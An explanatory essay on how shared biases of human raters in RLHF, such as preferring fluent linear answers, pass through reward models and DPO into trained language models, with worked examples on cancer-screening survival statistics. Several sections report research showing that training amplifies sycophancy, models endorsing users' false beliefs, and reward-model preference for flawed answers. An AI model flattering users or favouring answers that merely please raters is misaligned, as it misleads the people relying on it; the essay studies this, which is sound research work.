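# How the biases of human raters distort the reward signal in RLHF

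## How a rater's choice becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for adjusting a language model so that it gives the answers people prefer. After its initial training, a model continues text in the style of the text it was trained on, including text that is harmful or false. Developers therefore show people, called raters (or annotators or labellers), two or more answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A record of which of two answers a rater chose is a preference label. Developers use these labels to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a single score. They then train the language model, called the policy in this role, to write answers that score highly.

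Raters can favour an answer for reasons that have little to do with its quality. It may be worded the way they speak, or it may be the only one they could understand. The reward model is trained on their choices without the reasons behind them, so anything that consistently sways those choices can affect the scores it gives.

### One question, two answers

Suppose a user writes that five-year survival among cancer patients in their region has gone from 60% to 80% since a screening programme began, and asks whether the programme has saved lives. One possible answer stays within medicine:

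> Yes. Screening finds tumours before they cause symptoms. Tumours found early are smaller and less likely to have spread, so surgeons can more often remove them completely. More patients therefore live past five years. Out of every 100 patients, about 20 who would have died now survive.

Another draws on statistics as well:

> You cannot tell from that figure. Five-year survival is measured from diagnosis, and screening moves the diagnosis earlier. Someone whose tumour will kill them at 70 counts as a five-year survivor if doctors find it at 60 but not if they find it at 67, even though they die on the same day. Screening also finds slow tumours that would never have done harm, and those patients all count as survivors. A better measure would be deaths from this cancer per 100,000 residents, ideally compared in a randomised trial.

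The second answer is better because the first answer's conclusion does not follow. The survival rate can rise by twenty percentage points even if no death is postponed. Everything before that conclusion is sound, though, and a rater can check it sentence by sentence against common knowledge. To check the second answer, the rater has to know the point from which survival is measured and that some tumours are harmless, and then see that both facts affect the survival rate. The first answer is linear, meaning that it proceeds step by step within one field, while the second is cross-domain, meaning that its main point depends on combining knowledge from two or more fields.

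### From the screen to the weights

A rater who picks the linear answer may also be able to record how strongly they prefer it. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes scales of five or eight points that run from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. A scale with an even number of points rules out a tie. Most teams then discard the strength of the preference and keep only "chosen" and "rejected". In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had raters rank between four and nine answers at a time. The researchers then split each ranking into all the pairs it implied, which makes 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt.

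To get from choices to scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a hidden score $r$, and the chance that a rater chooses answer A over answer B for a prompt $x$ is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance. The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate scores from votes. If 70 raters in 100 choose the linear answer, the lead that fits best is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, so it can also score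 answers that no rater has seen. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices, because the formula uses only the differences between scores.

The policy then trains against these scores. Its objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Training seeks the highest average score for the policy's answers $y$, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance moved, and the KL coefficient β sets how heavily that distance is penalised, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text developers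 fitted it on, and because without the penalty the policy can collapse into a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues set β at 0.02. Any bias that raters share is part of the reward $r$, so training optimises for it along with everything else in $r$.

The same work by Rafailov and colleagues shows how to do without the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the total to one. Solved for the score, this gives

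$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it cancels because it depends only on the prompt and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between answers to the same prompt. The probability of each human choice can then be written in terms of the policy alone, so developers can fit the policy directly to the labels. Each update makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so, and the update is stronger when the policy's implied scores disagree with the rater's choice. For the survival question, training directly raises the probability of the linear answer's wording and lowers that of the cross-domain answer, without a separate scoring model. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is simpler to run than the full procedure, but it makes the same assumption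 about raters, and bias in the labels still reaches the policy.

### Who rates, and under what conditions

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They chose candidates whose judgements matched the researchers', with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35 and none had a doctorate. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Under the published instructions, which were written for the final evaluations, raters were to favour clear language and mark down long or rambling answers.

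The work has since grown. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. They summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and critique a set of replies. One guide calls for accurate help in a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. It is less certain how much accuracy counts in practice. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* describes raters who flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade facts, under guidelines that keep changing and sometimes contradict each other. If so, the linear answer would probably pass, because its mistake is not obvious.

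Pay varies widely. Outlier, Scale AI's platform, advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to figures from the Yale researcher Julián Posada in Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). Actual earnings may be lower than these advertised maximums. Infobae also cites Josh Dzieza's interviews with more than 30 platform workers, nearly all of whom described rising demands, less time per task and falling pay. A contractor in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* said that the client sharply cut the time for each task and that she lost her pay for any task that ran over. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union and advocacy report on data workers in the United States, also lists time pressure, along with unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training.

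Such accounts come from workers who agreed to talk, often anonymously. They show that tight time limits exist, but not how common they are or how they affect raters' choices. Still, a rater who loses pay after the allotted minutes has a reason to prefer whichever answer is quicker to judge, and few people will spend unpaid time looking up how epidemiologists define survival.

### What human preferences still decide in late 2026

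Human choices are now one of several sources of training signal. In mathematics and programming, a script can often check the result, and developers can build preference pairs automatically by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. In AI feedback, a language model compares the responses. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) notes that early studies found this performed about as well as human rating on benchmarks, or better, and was much cheaper. In a variant called constitutional AI, the model applies written principles, which people still choose.

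Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, as with a poem or a tone of voice. Preferences can also be used for questions like the survival question, which has a right answer, but one that no simple script can recognise in free prose. For such questions, AI companies have turned to professionals who write detailed criteria for a good answer. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language account of people in these jobs, puts the total spending in the billions of dollars. Human judgement then enters earlier, when someone writes the criteria, and that one person's preferences can govern the grading of many answers. A doctor's criteria for the survival question would catch the error only if the doctor knew to look for it.

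Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Anthropic and OpenAI both still use people. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review to improve its models, and Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors had lost their jobs for having a chatbot do the rating. Some labels recorded as human are therefore presumably a chatbot's.

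### Three kinds of preference, and three reasons why raters disagree

A cultural preference is one that a rater shares with people of the same country, language or upbringing. For example, the InstructGPT instructions warned raters that "football" should not mean American football. An American might approve an answer about quarterbacks without noticing the assumption.

Professional preferences come from training in an occupation. A surgeon may favour the linear answer on cancer survival because it moves from the tumour to the treatment, as surgeons do when they reason. An epidemiologist would first look for the number of patients used to calculate the survival rate.

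A metacognitive preference rests on the rater's sense of having understood or checked an answer, whether or not that sense is right. A rater who picks the linear answer because every step was easy to follow has this kind of preference. Psychologists call that ease processing fluency, and people can mistake it for truth. The kinds of preference overlap, since the surgeon finds the linear answer easy partly because it is familiar. The label does not distinguish between them.

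A label also doesn't show whether the rater was careless, biased or had different tastes. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes a contractor who sometimes chose without looking and sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose. Random error favors neither answer. If a fifth of raters clicked at random, a 70% vote for the linear answer would shrink to 66% and its lead in score from 0.85 to 0.66, but it would still rank first. A shared bias pushes many raters in the same direction, so collecting more labels only measures the bias more precisely. Readers can also legitimately differ in taste. If one wants two sentences and another wants warmth, neither is mistaken, but a single score per answer cannot satisfy both.

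Agreement rates do not show whether carelessness, taste, or a shared bias is influencing raters' choices. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate, unscreened group agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. Carelessness or differences in taste could explain the remaining disagreement, while a shared bias would increase agreement.

### Distortion from what?

Calling a label distorted assumes that there is something it should have matched. Coyne separates three accounts of what a label is for. The first, extension, treats raters as stand-ins for the designers, who should choose as the designers would. The second treats a label as evidence, either about a fact or about what some community believes or prefers. The third gives raters authority of their own. As a representative sample of the public, they may decide how the system should behave, much as a small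 legislature would, and the designers have reason to comply even when they disagree.

The label that favours the linear answer is a distortion as evidence about the fact, because that answer's conclusion is false, but it may accurately reflect what readers like. If a representative panel had picked the linear answer, the authority account would give the designers some reason to honour the choice, although Coyne allows that such authority has limits. That reason doesn't extend to the choices of forty contractors selected for agreeing with OpenAI's researchers, because they are not a representative panel.

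On the extension account, whether a rater's choice is correct depends on what the designers want, which can change. Ouyang and colleagues, who said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, had raters put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who chose the confident "yes" because it seemed more helpful could therefore have followed the instructions in training and broken them in evaluation. Coyne also objects that telling raters to judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful and harmless does not tell them whose idea of those words to apply, and that the resulting labels are likely to mix several standards.

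Coyne recommends splitting rating into separate dimensions and choosing an account for each. He would treat labels on factual accuracy as evidence, because whether an answer is accurate doesn't depend on what anyone believes. At least the conclusion of an answer to the survival question can be judged this way, so a preference for the linear answer is a distortion in the full sense. On tone, Coyne sees no objective fact about whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and he leaves the choice largely to the designers. Anyone who says that raters have distorted the signal on tone therefore needs to name the people whose judgement the labels were supposed to follow.

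## What the mathematics predicts when raters share a bias

Splitting the Bradley-Terry model's hidden score into two parts makes it possible to follow a shared bias through training:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b(x,y)$$

The quality $q$ is what developers want raters to judge, and the bias $b$ is what raters add for other reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that the cross-domain answer to the survival question is better by 0.3, but raters add 0.7 to the linear answer because it is easier to follow. Unbiased raters would choose the linear answer in σ(−0.3), or 43%, of comparisons. With the bias, the linear answer scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 higher, so raters choose it in σ(0.4), or 60%, of comparisons.

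### More labels reduce only the random error

With 100 votes, the 95% margin of error on the estimated lead is about 0.4, so a developer can barely tell the linear answer's lead from a tie. With 10,000 votes, the margin falls to 0.04. The estimate is still 0.4, but the difference in quality is −0.3, and more votes won't close that gap of 0.7. Taking a majority vote increases the preference for the worse answer. One rater picks the linear answer 60% of the time, while a majority of 101 independent raters picks it about 98% of the time.

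Raters also differ in how reliably they choose the answer they score higher. The rationality parameter ρ models this by multiplying the score difference, so the linear answer wins a fraction σ(0.4ρ) of comparisons. It wins 55% at ρ = 0.5 and 69% at ρ = 2, and the cross-domain answer wins less than half at any positive ρ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says that a common way to model these differences is to give each rater a separate rationality parameter. Developers can then give careless raters less weight, but raters who apply the shared bias consistently will get more weight because they look reliable.

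Even raters' inconsistency may not be random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that it leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters' errors had cancelled out, removing them probably wouldn't have moved the average that far. The comparison doesn't show which set of ratings was closer to the truth.

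### Why labels cannot separate quality from bias

A developer might hope to estimate $q$ and $b$ separately and throw $b$ away. The chance that a rater chooses answer A over answer B is

$$\sigma\big(q(A) - q(B) + b(A) - b(B)\big)$$

A rival explanation is that quality is $q + b$ and nobody is biased. Every vote has the same probability under both explanations, so no number of votes can favour one over the other. For the survival question, the cross-domain answer could be better by 0.3, with ease adding 0.7 to the linear answer's score, or the linear answer could really be better by 0.4. Under both explanations, the linear answer is expected to win 60% of comparisons.

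*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves a version of this for individual raters. In its model, each rater has a personal bias towards answers with some declared attribute, such as length. As long as the raters' assignments overlap enough, the votes determine how much more biased one rater is than another, but not the average bias. Suppose one group of raters chooses the linear answer 60% of the time and another group 43%. The first group then favours it by 0.7 more in log-odds (the logarithm of wins divided by losses, the scale the scores use). The votes aren't enough to determine whether the first group likes linear answers too much or the second likes them too little. Comparisons between two linear answers don't have this problem, because the same bias applies to both and cancels.

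Ferrara and colleagues gave simulated raters a known shared bias to see how training would affect it. They ended each answer in a dataset with a signature whose first name suggested a woman or a man, and a Black or a white person. Sixty simulated raters then voted with an average bias of about 1.0 in log-odds towards women's names and the same towards Black-coded names. The starting models signed with each kind of name about half the time. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), the favoured names appeared with a probability of 96% to 99%. Because the votes were simulated, the experiment is evidence about DPO and not about human prejudice.

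The problem goes beyond the Bradley-Terry model. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to work out what someone wants from what they do. It models a person as a reward function, which represents their goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into behaviour and contains all their irrationality. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. Acting on a guess about the person's goals is therefore risky, because their behaviour cannot rule out goals for which the guess leads to at least half the worst possible loss.

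Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations of a person's behavior does not rule out absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and by that measure absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. Another reverses both the goals and the planner, so that the person wants the opposite and fails every time. In the survival question, a rater might want accurate answers and be misled by ease, want easy answers and choose them flawlessly, or want bad answers and consistently fail to find them.

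The argument about simplicity is less secure than the proof. It depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, and the claim that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones is a conjecture. Still, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from it that inferring goals requires normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People constantly make such assumptions about one another, and often agree. For the survival question, it is enough to assume that a rater who wants the truth would not knowingly choose a false conclusion. An epidemiologist can then check the conclusion, which adds information that the votes do not contain.

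### From 60% of votes to 95% of answers

Suppose the starting model gives only these two answers to the survival question and gives the linear one 70% of the time. Let the KL coefficient β be 0.2. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so only the ratio between the two answers matters:

- The starting odds on the linear answer are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33.
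- Its lead of 0.4 multiplies those odds by $e^{0.4/0.2} = e^{2}$, or 7.39.
- The new odds are 2.33 × 7.39 = 17.2, which is a probability of 17.2/18.2, or about 95%.

Without the bias, the linear answer trails by 0.3. Its odds are multiplied by $e^{-0.3/0.2} = e^{-1.5}$, or 0.22, and fall to 0.52, a probability of about 34%. The bias alone therefore multiplies the odds by $e^{0.7/0.2}$, or about 33. It raises the linear answer's vote share by 17 percentage points, but raises its probability in the trained policy by about 60 points.

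A smaller β widens the difference:

| KL coefficient β | Share of linear answers with the bias | Share without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 10% |

Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so these values of β mean little for a system whose scores are on a different scale.

A smaller bias can weaken training's correction without changing which answer most raters prefer. If raters added only 0.2 to the linear answer, the cross-domain answer would still lead by 0.1 and win just over half the votes. Training would then lower the linear answer's share from 70% to 59%, compared with 34% under unbiased labels. Once the bias exceeds the 0.3 difference in quality, training raises the linear answer's share instead of lowering it, and a smaller β makes the increase larger.

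### The covariance theorem

A real model can give countless answers to one prompt, and their scores vary. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general rule for which traits become more common. They apply it to sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but it holds for any trait $g(x,y)$ measured on a bounded scale. For example, $g$ could be 1 for a linear answer and 0 for any other. With β as the KL coefficient, the ideal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

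$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

The left side is the change in the trait's average. The denominator on the right is always positive, so the average rises exactly when the trait is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward, $e^{r/\beta}$, among the starting model's answers.

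The proof starts from the ideal policy, which multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the starting model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$. The trait's new average is therefore $\mathbb{E}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$. Subtracting the old average, $\mathbb{E}[g]$, gives $\big(\mathbb{E}[g\,e^{r/\beta}] - \mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]\big)/Z$, and the expression in the large brackets is by definition the covariance of $g$ and $e^{r/\beta}$.

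The recurring example gives the same result as before. If the cross-domain answer scores 0 and the linear one 0.4, their exponentiated rewards are 1 and 7.39, which average 5.47 under the starting model. For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance is the share of answers with it, times the share without it, times the difference between the two groups' average exponentiated rewards. Here that is 0.7 × 0.3 × 6.39, or 1.34. Dividing by 5.47 gives a rise of 24.5 percentage points in the share of linear answers, from 70% to 94.5%.

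The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave the linear answer 1% of the time, the same scores would raise that to only 7%. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little sycophancy to amplify when the starting model is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes.

Under weak optimisation, a trait becomes more common if answers with it score higher on average than answers without it. Under strong optimisation, a few exceptional scores can reverse that. Suppose every linear answer scores 1, while nine in ten cross-domain answers score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually clear, scores 5. Linear answers have the higher average, at 1 against 0.5. With weak optimisation (β = 5), training raises their share from 70% to 71%. With strong optimisation (β = 1), it lowers their share to 29%, because each unusually clear answer is weighted by $e^5$, about 148, and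 each linear answer by only $e$, about 2.7. Shapira and colleagues construct a case of this kind to show that stronger optimisation can reverse the direction of a shift.

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N selection, the starting model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The matching theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\; U^{N-1}\big)$$

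where $U$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the one in question. Only the ranking counts here. If the bias puts every linear answer above every cross-domain one, best-of-4 returns a cross-domain answer only when all four candidates are cross-domain. That happens 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, of the time, so the linear share is about 99%. If the ranking followed quality instead, the linear share would be 0.7⁴, or 24%. A lead of 0.01 has as much effect as a lead of 0.4, whereas training with β = 0.2 would turn a lead of 0.01 into a rise of only about one percentage point.

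### How much rater bias it takes

Shapira and colleagues connect the reward model to its raters using only pairs in which one answer has the trait and the other lacks it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters choose the answer with the trait, then average over the pairs. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model reproduces them exactly, this average equals the difference in mean reward. A positive average therefore means that weak optimisation will strengthen the trait.

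A few cases in which raters overwhelmingly reject the linear answer can outweigh many mild preferences for it, so its average log-odds can be negative even if it wins most votes. Suppose it wins 60% of the votes in nine mixed pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, where its error is obvious. It still wins 54% of all votes, but its log-odds are 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, which makes the average slightly negative.

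Real reward models do not reproduce choices exactly, so Shapira and colleagues calculate how large the error can be with the result still guaranteed. If the real and predicted choice probabilities on mixed pairs all lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by 3 percentage points on average, then an average log-odds above 0.33 guarantees a positive reward gap. The recurring example, at 0.4, is above this threshold. If the average error is 5 points, the threshold rises to 0.56, and a positive gap is no longer guaranteed in the example.

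Their experiments first tested public reward models trained on human comparisons, using factual questions in which a user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to be accurate and correct any mistake. The reward models then scored all 128. The correcting answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30% to 40%, and this share was similar for reward models of different sizes. Style may explain some of the difference in scores, since answers written to agree may sound more encouraging, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment.

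They next divided the prompts by which kind of answer had scored higher and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. Considering more candidates increased sycophancy on prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the rest. Because they used the same reward model to divide the prompts and choose the answers, this result mainly confirms that a reward gap found in one model's answers carries over to another's. The experiments did not measure the raters' bias, so the claim that biased raters produce a biased reward model rests on the proof.

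Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias may arise because raters prefer supportive answers or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, sycophancy should be worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers.

### Typicality bias sharpens the starting model

A shared bias may also favour whatever is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model typicality bias as a bonus for text that a language model finds probable:

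$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The weight α sets the size of the bonus. Their version includes a noise term as well, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels when raters compare two answers. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\left(q(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}$$

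The last step rewrites $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$ as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\alpha/\beta}$, which brings the total exponent on $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to $1 + \alpha/\beta$. Without typicality bias, $\alpha = 0$ and the exponent is 1. Any positive $\alpha$ makes it larger, which shifts probability toward answers that were already probable and away from the rest.

Suppose ten answers are equally good, and the starting model gives the most typical one 19% of the time and each of the others 9%. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.2, the exponent is 2 and the most typical answer's share rises to 33%. If β falls to 0.05, the exponent is 5 and the share reaches 82%. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse, and here it happens even though no answer is better than the others.

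Unlike the fixed bonus of 0.7, typicality bias depends on the starting probabilities. It would help the linear answer to the survival question only if the starting model gave that answer a higher probability than the cross-domain one. That seems plausible for an answer that stays with a familiar story, but it would need to be measured. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of α, about 0.6 in one dataset, can't be used directly in the exponent because they fitted it to the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

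### Could stress shift raters together?

Shared working conditions could also bias raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress makes raters favour answers that immediately acknowledge and validate a user's feelings. In their model, a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from stressed raters, and stress changes their probability of making a particular choice by $\delta$. The overall probability of that choice then changes by $f\delta$.

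If $f$ is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, to take illustrative values, a comparison shifts from 50–50 to 53–47 in favor of the validating answer, which gives that answer a lead of 0.12 in score. At β = 0.2, this lead multiplies the answer's odds by $e^{0.12/0.2}$, or about 1.8, so a policy that initially gave it half the time would give it about 65% of the time after training.

Raters who work for the same company on the same schedule may also make similar errors, so their votes are not independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group. Those votes are only about as informative as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the estimate less precise, but the average shift would still be 3 points if every rater worked alone.

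Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make clear that no one has tested their hypothesis. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers repeatedly see violent or abusive material. Some of those workers may also rate chatbot answers, and some prompts in preference work are distressing, but public information doesn't show how often either happens. The main prediction is that raters' preference for validating answers grows with exposure to disturbing content. Testing it would require individual raters' records, which companies keep private. The proposed pilot study would check whether researchers can measure the predicted style in public models, but it could not identify the cause. The hypothesis concerns emotional support. Strained raters might also prefer easier reasoning, but that would be a separate hypothesis.

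### What the results assume

The predictions about trained policies assume that training reaches the exact balance between reward and the KL penalty. Tracing a policy's behaviour back to its raters also requires assuming that the reward model fits the choices of the whole rater population. In practice, developers have a limited number of labels, and training only approximates the best policy. A reward model might miss a bias in the labels, or extend it to kinds of answer that no rater saw.

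A single score per answer can also misrepresent raters whose biases conflict. In the planted-name experiment by Ferrara and colleagues, a third of the simulated raters leaned against Black-coded names. Their votes partly cancelled the others', so in pairs that differed only in the name, the log-odds of the favoured side winning were 0.70, although the average bias was 1.13. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* leaves open whether a reward model should aim at the average rater, a subgroup or each individual, and when sparse and conflicting votes can identify any of these.

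Ferrara and colleagues also trained models on votes from 227 people. The voters favored longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, almost equally, at 0.99 and 0.98 in log-odds. Some of this preference may reflect real quality, since a longer answer is sometimes better. DPO made a small model's answers 96 tokens longer on average, a rise of about a third, but raised the share of answers with Markdown by only 3.5 percentage points, within the variation between training runs. Two preferences of nearly equal strength had very different effects on the model, so the size of a bias in the votes is a poor predictor of how far training will move a real policy.

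## What psychology and peer review show about judging fluent and cross-domain work

In the numerical example, we assumed that raters added 0.7 to the linear answer's score because it was easier to follow. Psychologists have measured how ease affects what people believe, and others have studied how reviewers treat work that joins several fields. None of the studies below tested whether raters of chatbot answers prefer linear answers to better cross-domain ones, so applying the findings to RLHF is an inference.

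### How a rater could end up choosing the worse answer

A rater with no training in medicine or statistics might have a few minutes to compare the two answers about cancer screening. The linear answer is easy to read because most people already believe that a small problem is easier to fix than a large one, and this ease makes it seem true. The rater could repeat the explanation to a friend, and takes this as a sign that they understand the subject. They also check each sentence against what they already know and find no conflict.

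The cross-domain answer takes more work to judge, and the rater may be able to check only part of it. It also looks less like the health advice they have trusted before. If the rater runs out of time at this point, they will have made up their mind about the linear answer but still be unsure about the cross-domain one.

A given rater might go through only some of this, and the evidence for each part differs a great deal in strength.

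### Ease and judged truth

A message can be easy to take in for reasons unrelated to its content. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list the contrast between print and background, readable handwriting and fonts, clear sound and a familiar accent. To test whether such ease affects belief, Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, gave 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". The statements appeared on a white screen, some in blue or red, which stood out clearly, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which stood out less. Students judged a statement true more often when its colour was easy to see. Colour has no bearing on whether a statement about geography is true, so in the notation used earlier this is a bonus $b$ without any difference in quality $q$.

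The bonus was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Repetition has a larger effect. In a meta-analysis of 70 studies, Dechêne and colleagues (2010) found that repeating a statement raises its judged truth by about 0.49 standard deviations. Repetition may also better explain how raters judge the survival question, since most will have heard many times that early detection saves lives, but few that survival rates can rise without anyone living longer.

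Showing raters two answers side by side could strengthen the effect. *High fluency can improve recognition sensitivity based on learned metacognitive expectations* cites experiments in which easy material seemed truer or more likeable only when participants also saw difficult material in the same test. A rater who compares an easy answer with a hard one sees the same contrast. According to the same article, people learn from experience how to interpret ease, and some kinds of experience reverse that interpretation. Raters who had often been misled by fluent answers might learn to distrust them, but only if someone told them which answers were wrong.

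Developers can't rely on the difficulty of a cross-domain answer to make raters think harder. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, which reviews how doctors assess their own knowledge, notes that some experiments have found that difficulty prompts more analytic thinking, while others have cast doubt on this.

Coloured text is also very different from a chatbot's reasoning. Two answers on a rater's screen normally share a font, so if one is harder to read, the cause is its ideas or wording. Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations* argues that contrived effects like those of coloured text are unlikely to harm studying in more natural settings. It recommends that researchers look at realistic differences instead, such as how clearly a teacher presents the material.

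### The feeling of having understood

In *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*, Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues showed students a 22-minute recorded lecture, which the same instructor gave either in a strong, confident and deliberate manner or less fluently. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, found that the fluent version raised students' estimates of how much they had learned but not their test scores. *Cognitive perspectives* describes a similar result, in which students thought they had learned more from a teacher who stood upright and made eye contact, although they had not.

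The finding has not held up consistently. Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020) revisited an earlier experiment by Carpenter's group and concluded that *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*. If clear delivery sometimes helps people learn, then some of a rater's preference for a clear answer is a judgement about quality and belongs in $q$, because even a correct answer is less useful if nobody can follow it.

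Those experiments changed only the delivery, whereas Deslauriers and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, changed how hard students had to work. They randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses to either lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors or active classes. Both groups had the same content and handouts, and the instructor did not promote either method. Students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less.

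The students' complaints suggest why. The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning* says that some of them called the active classes "disjointed" in interviews and disliked the frequent switches between group work and the instructor's feedback. They also worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. A cross-domain answer also makes its reader switch, in this case between tumours and the definition of a rate. Readers could come away better informed but less satisfied, and a preference label records only how satisfied they were.

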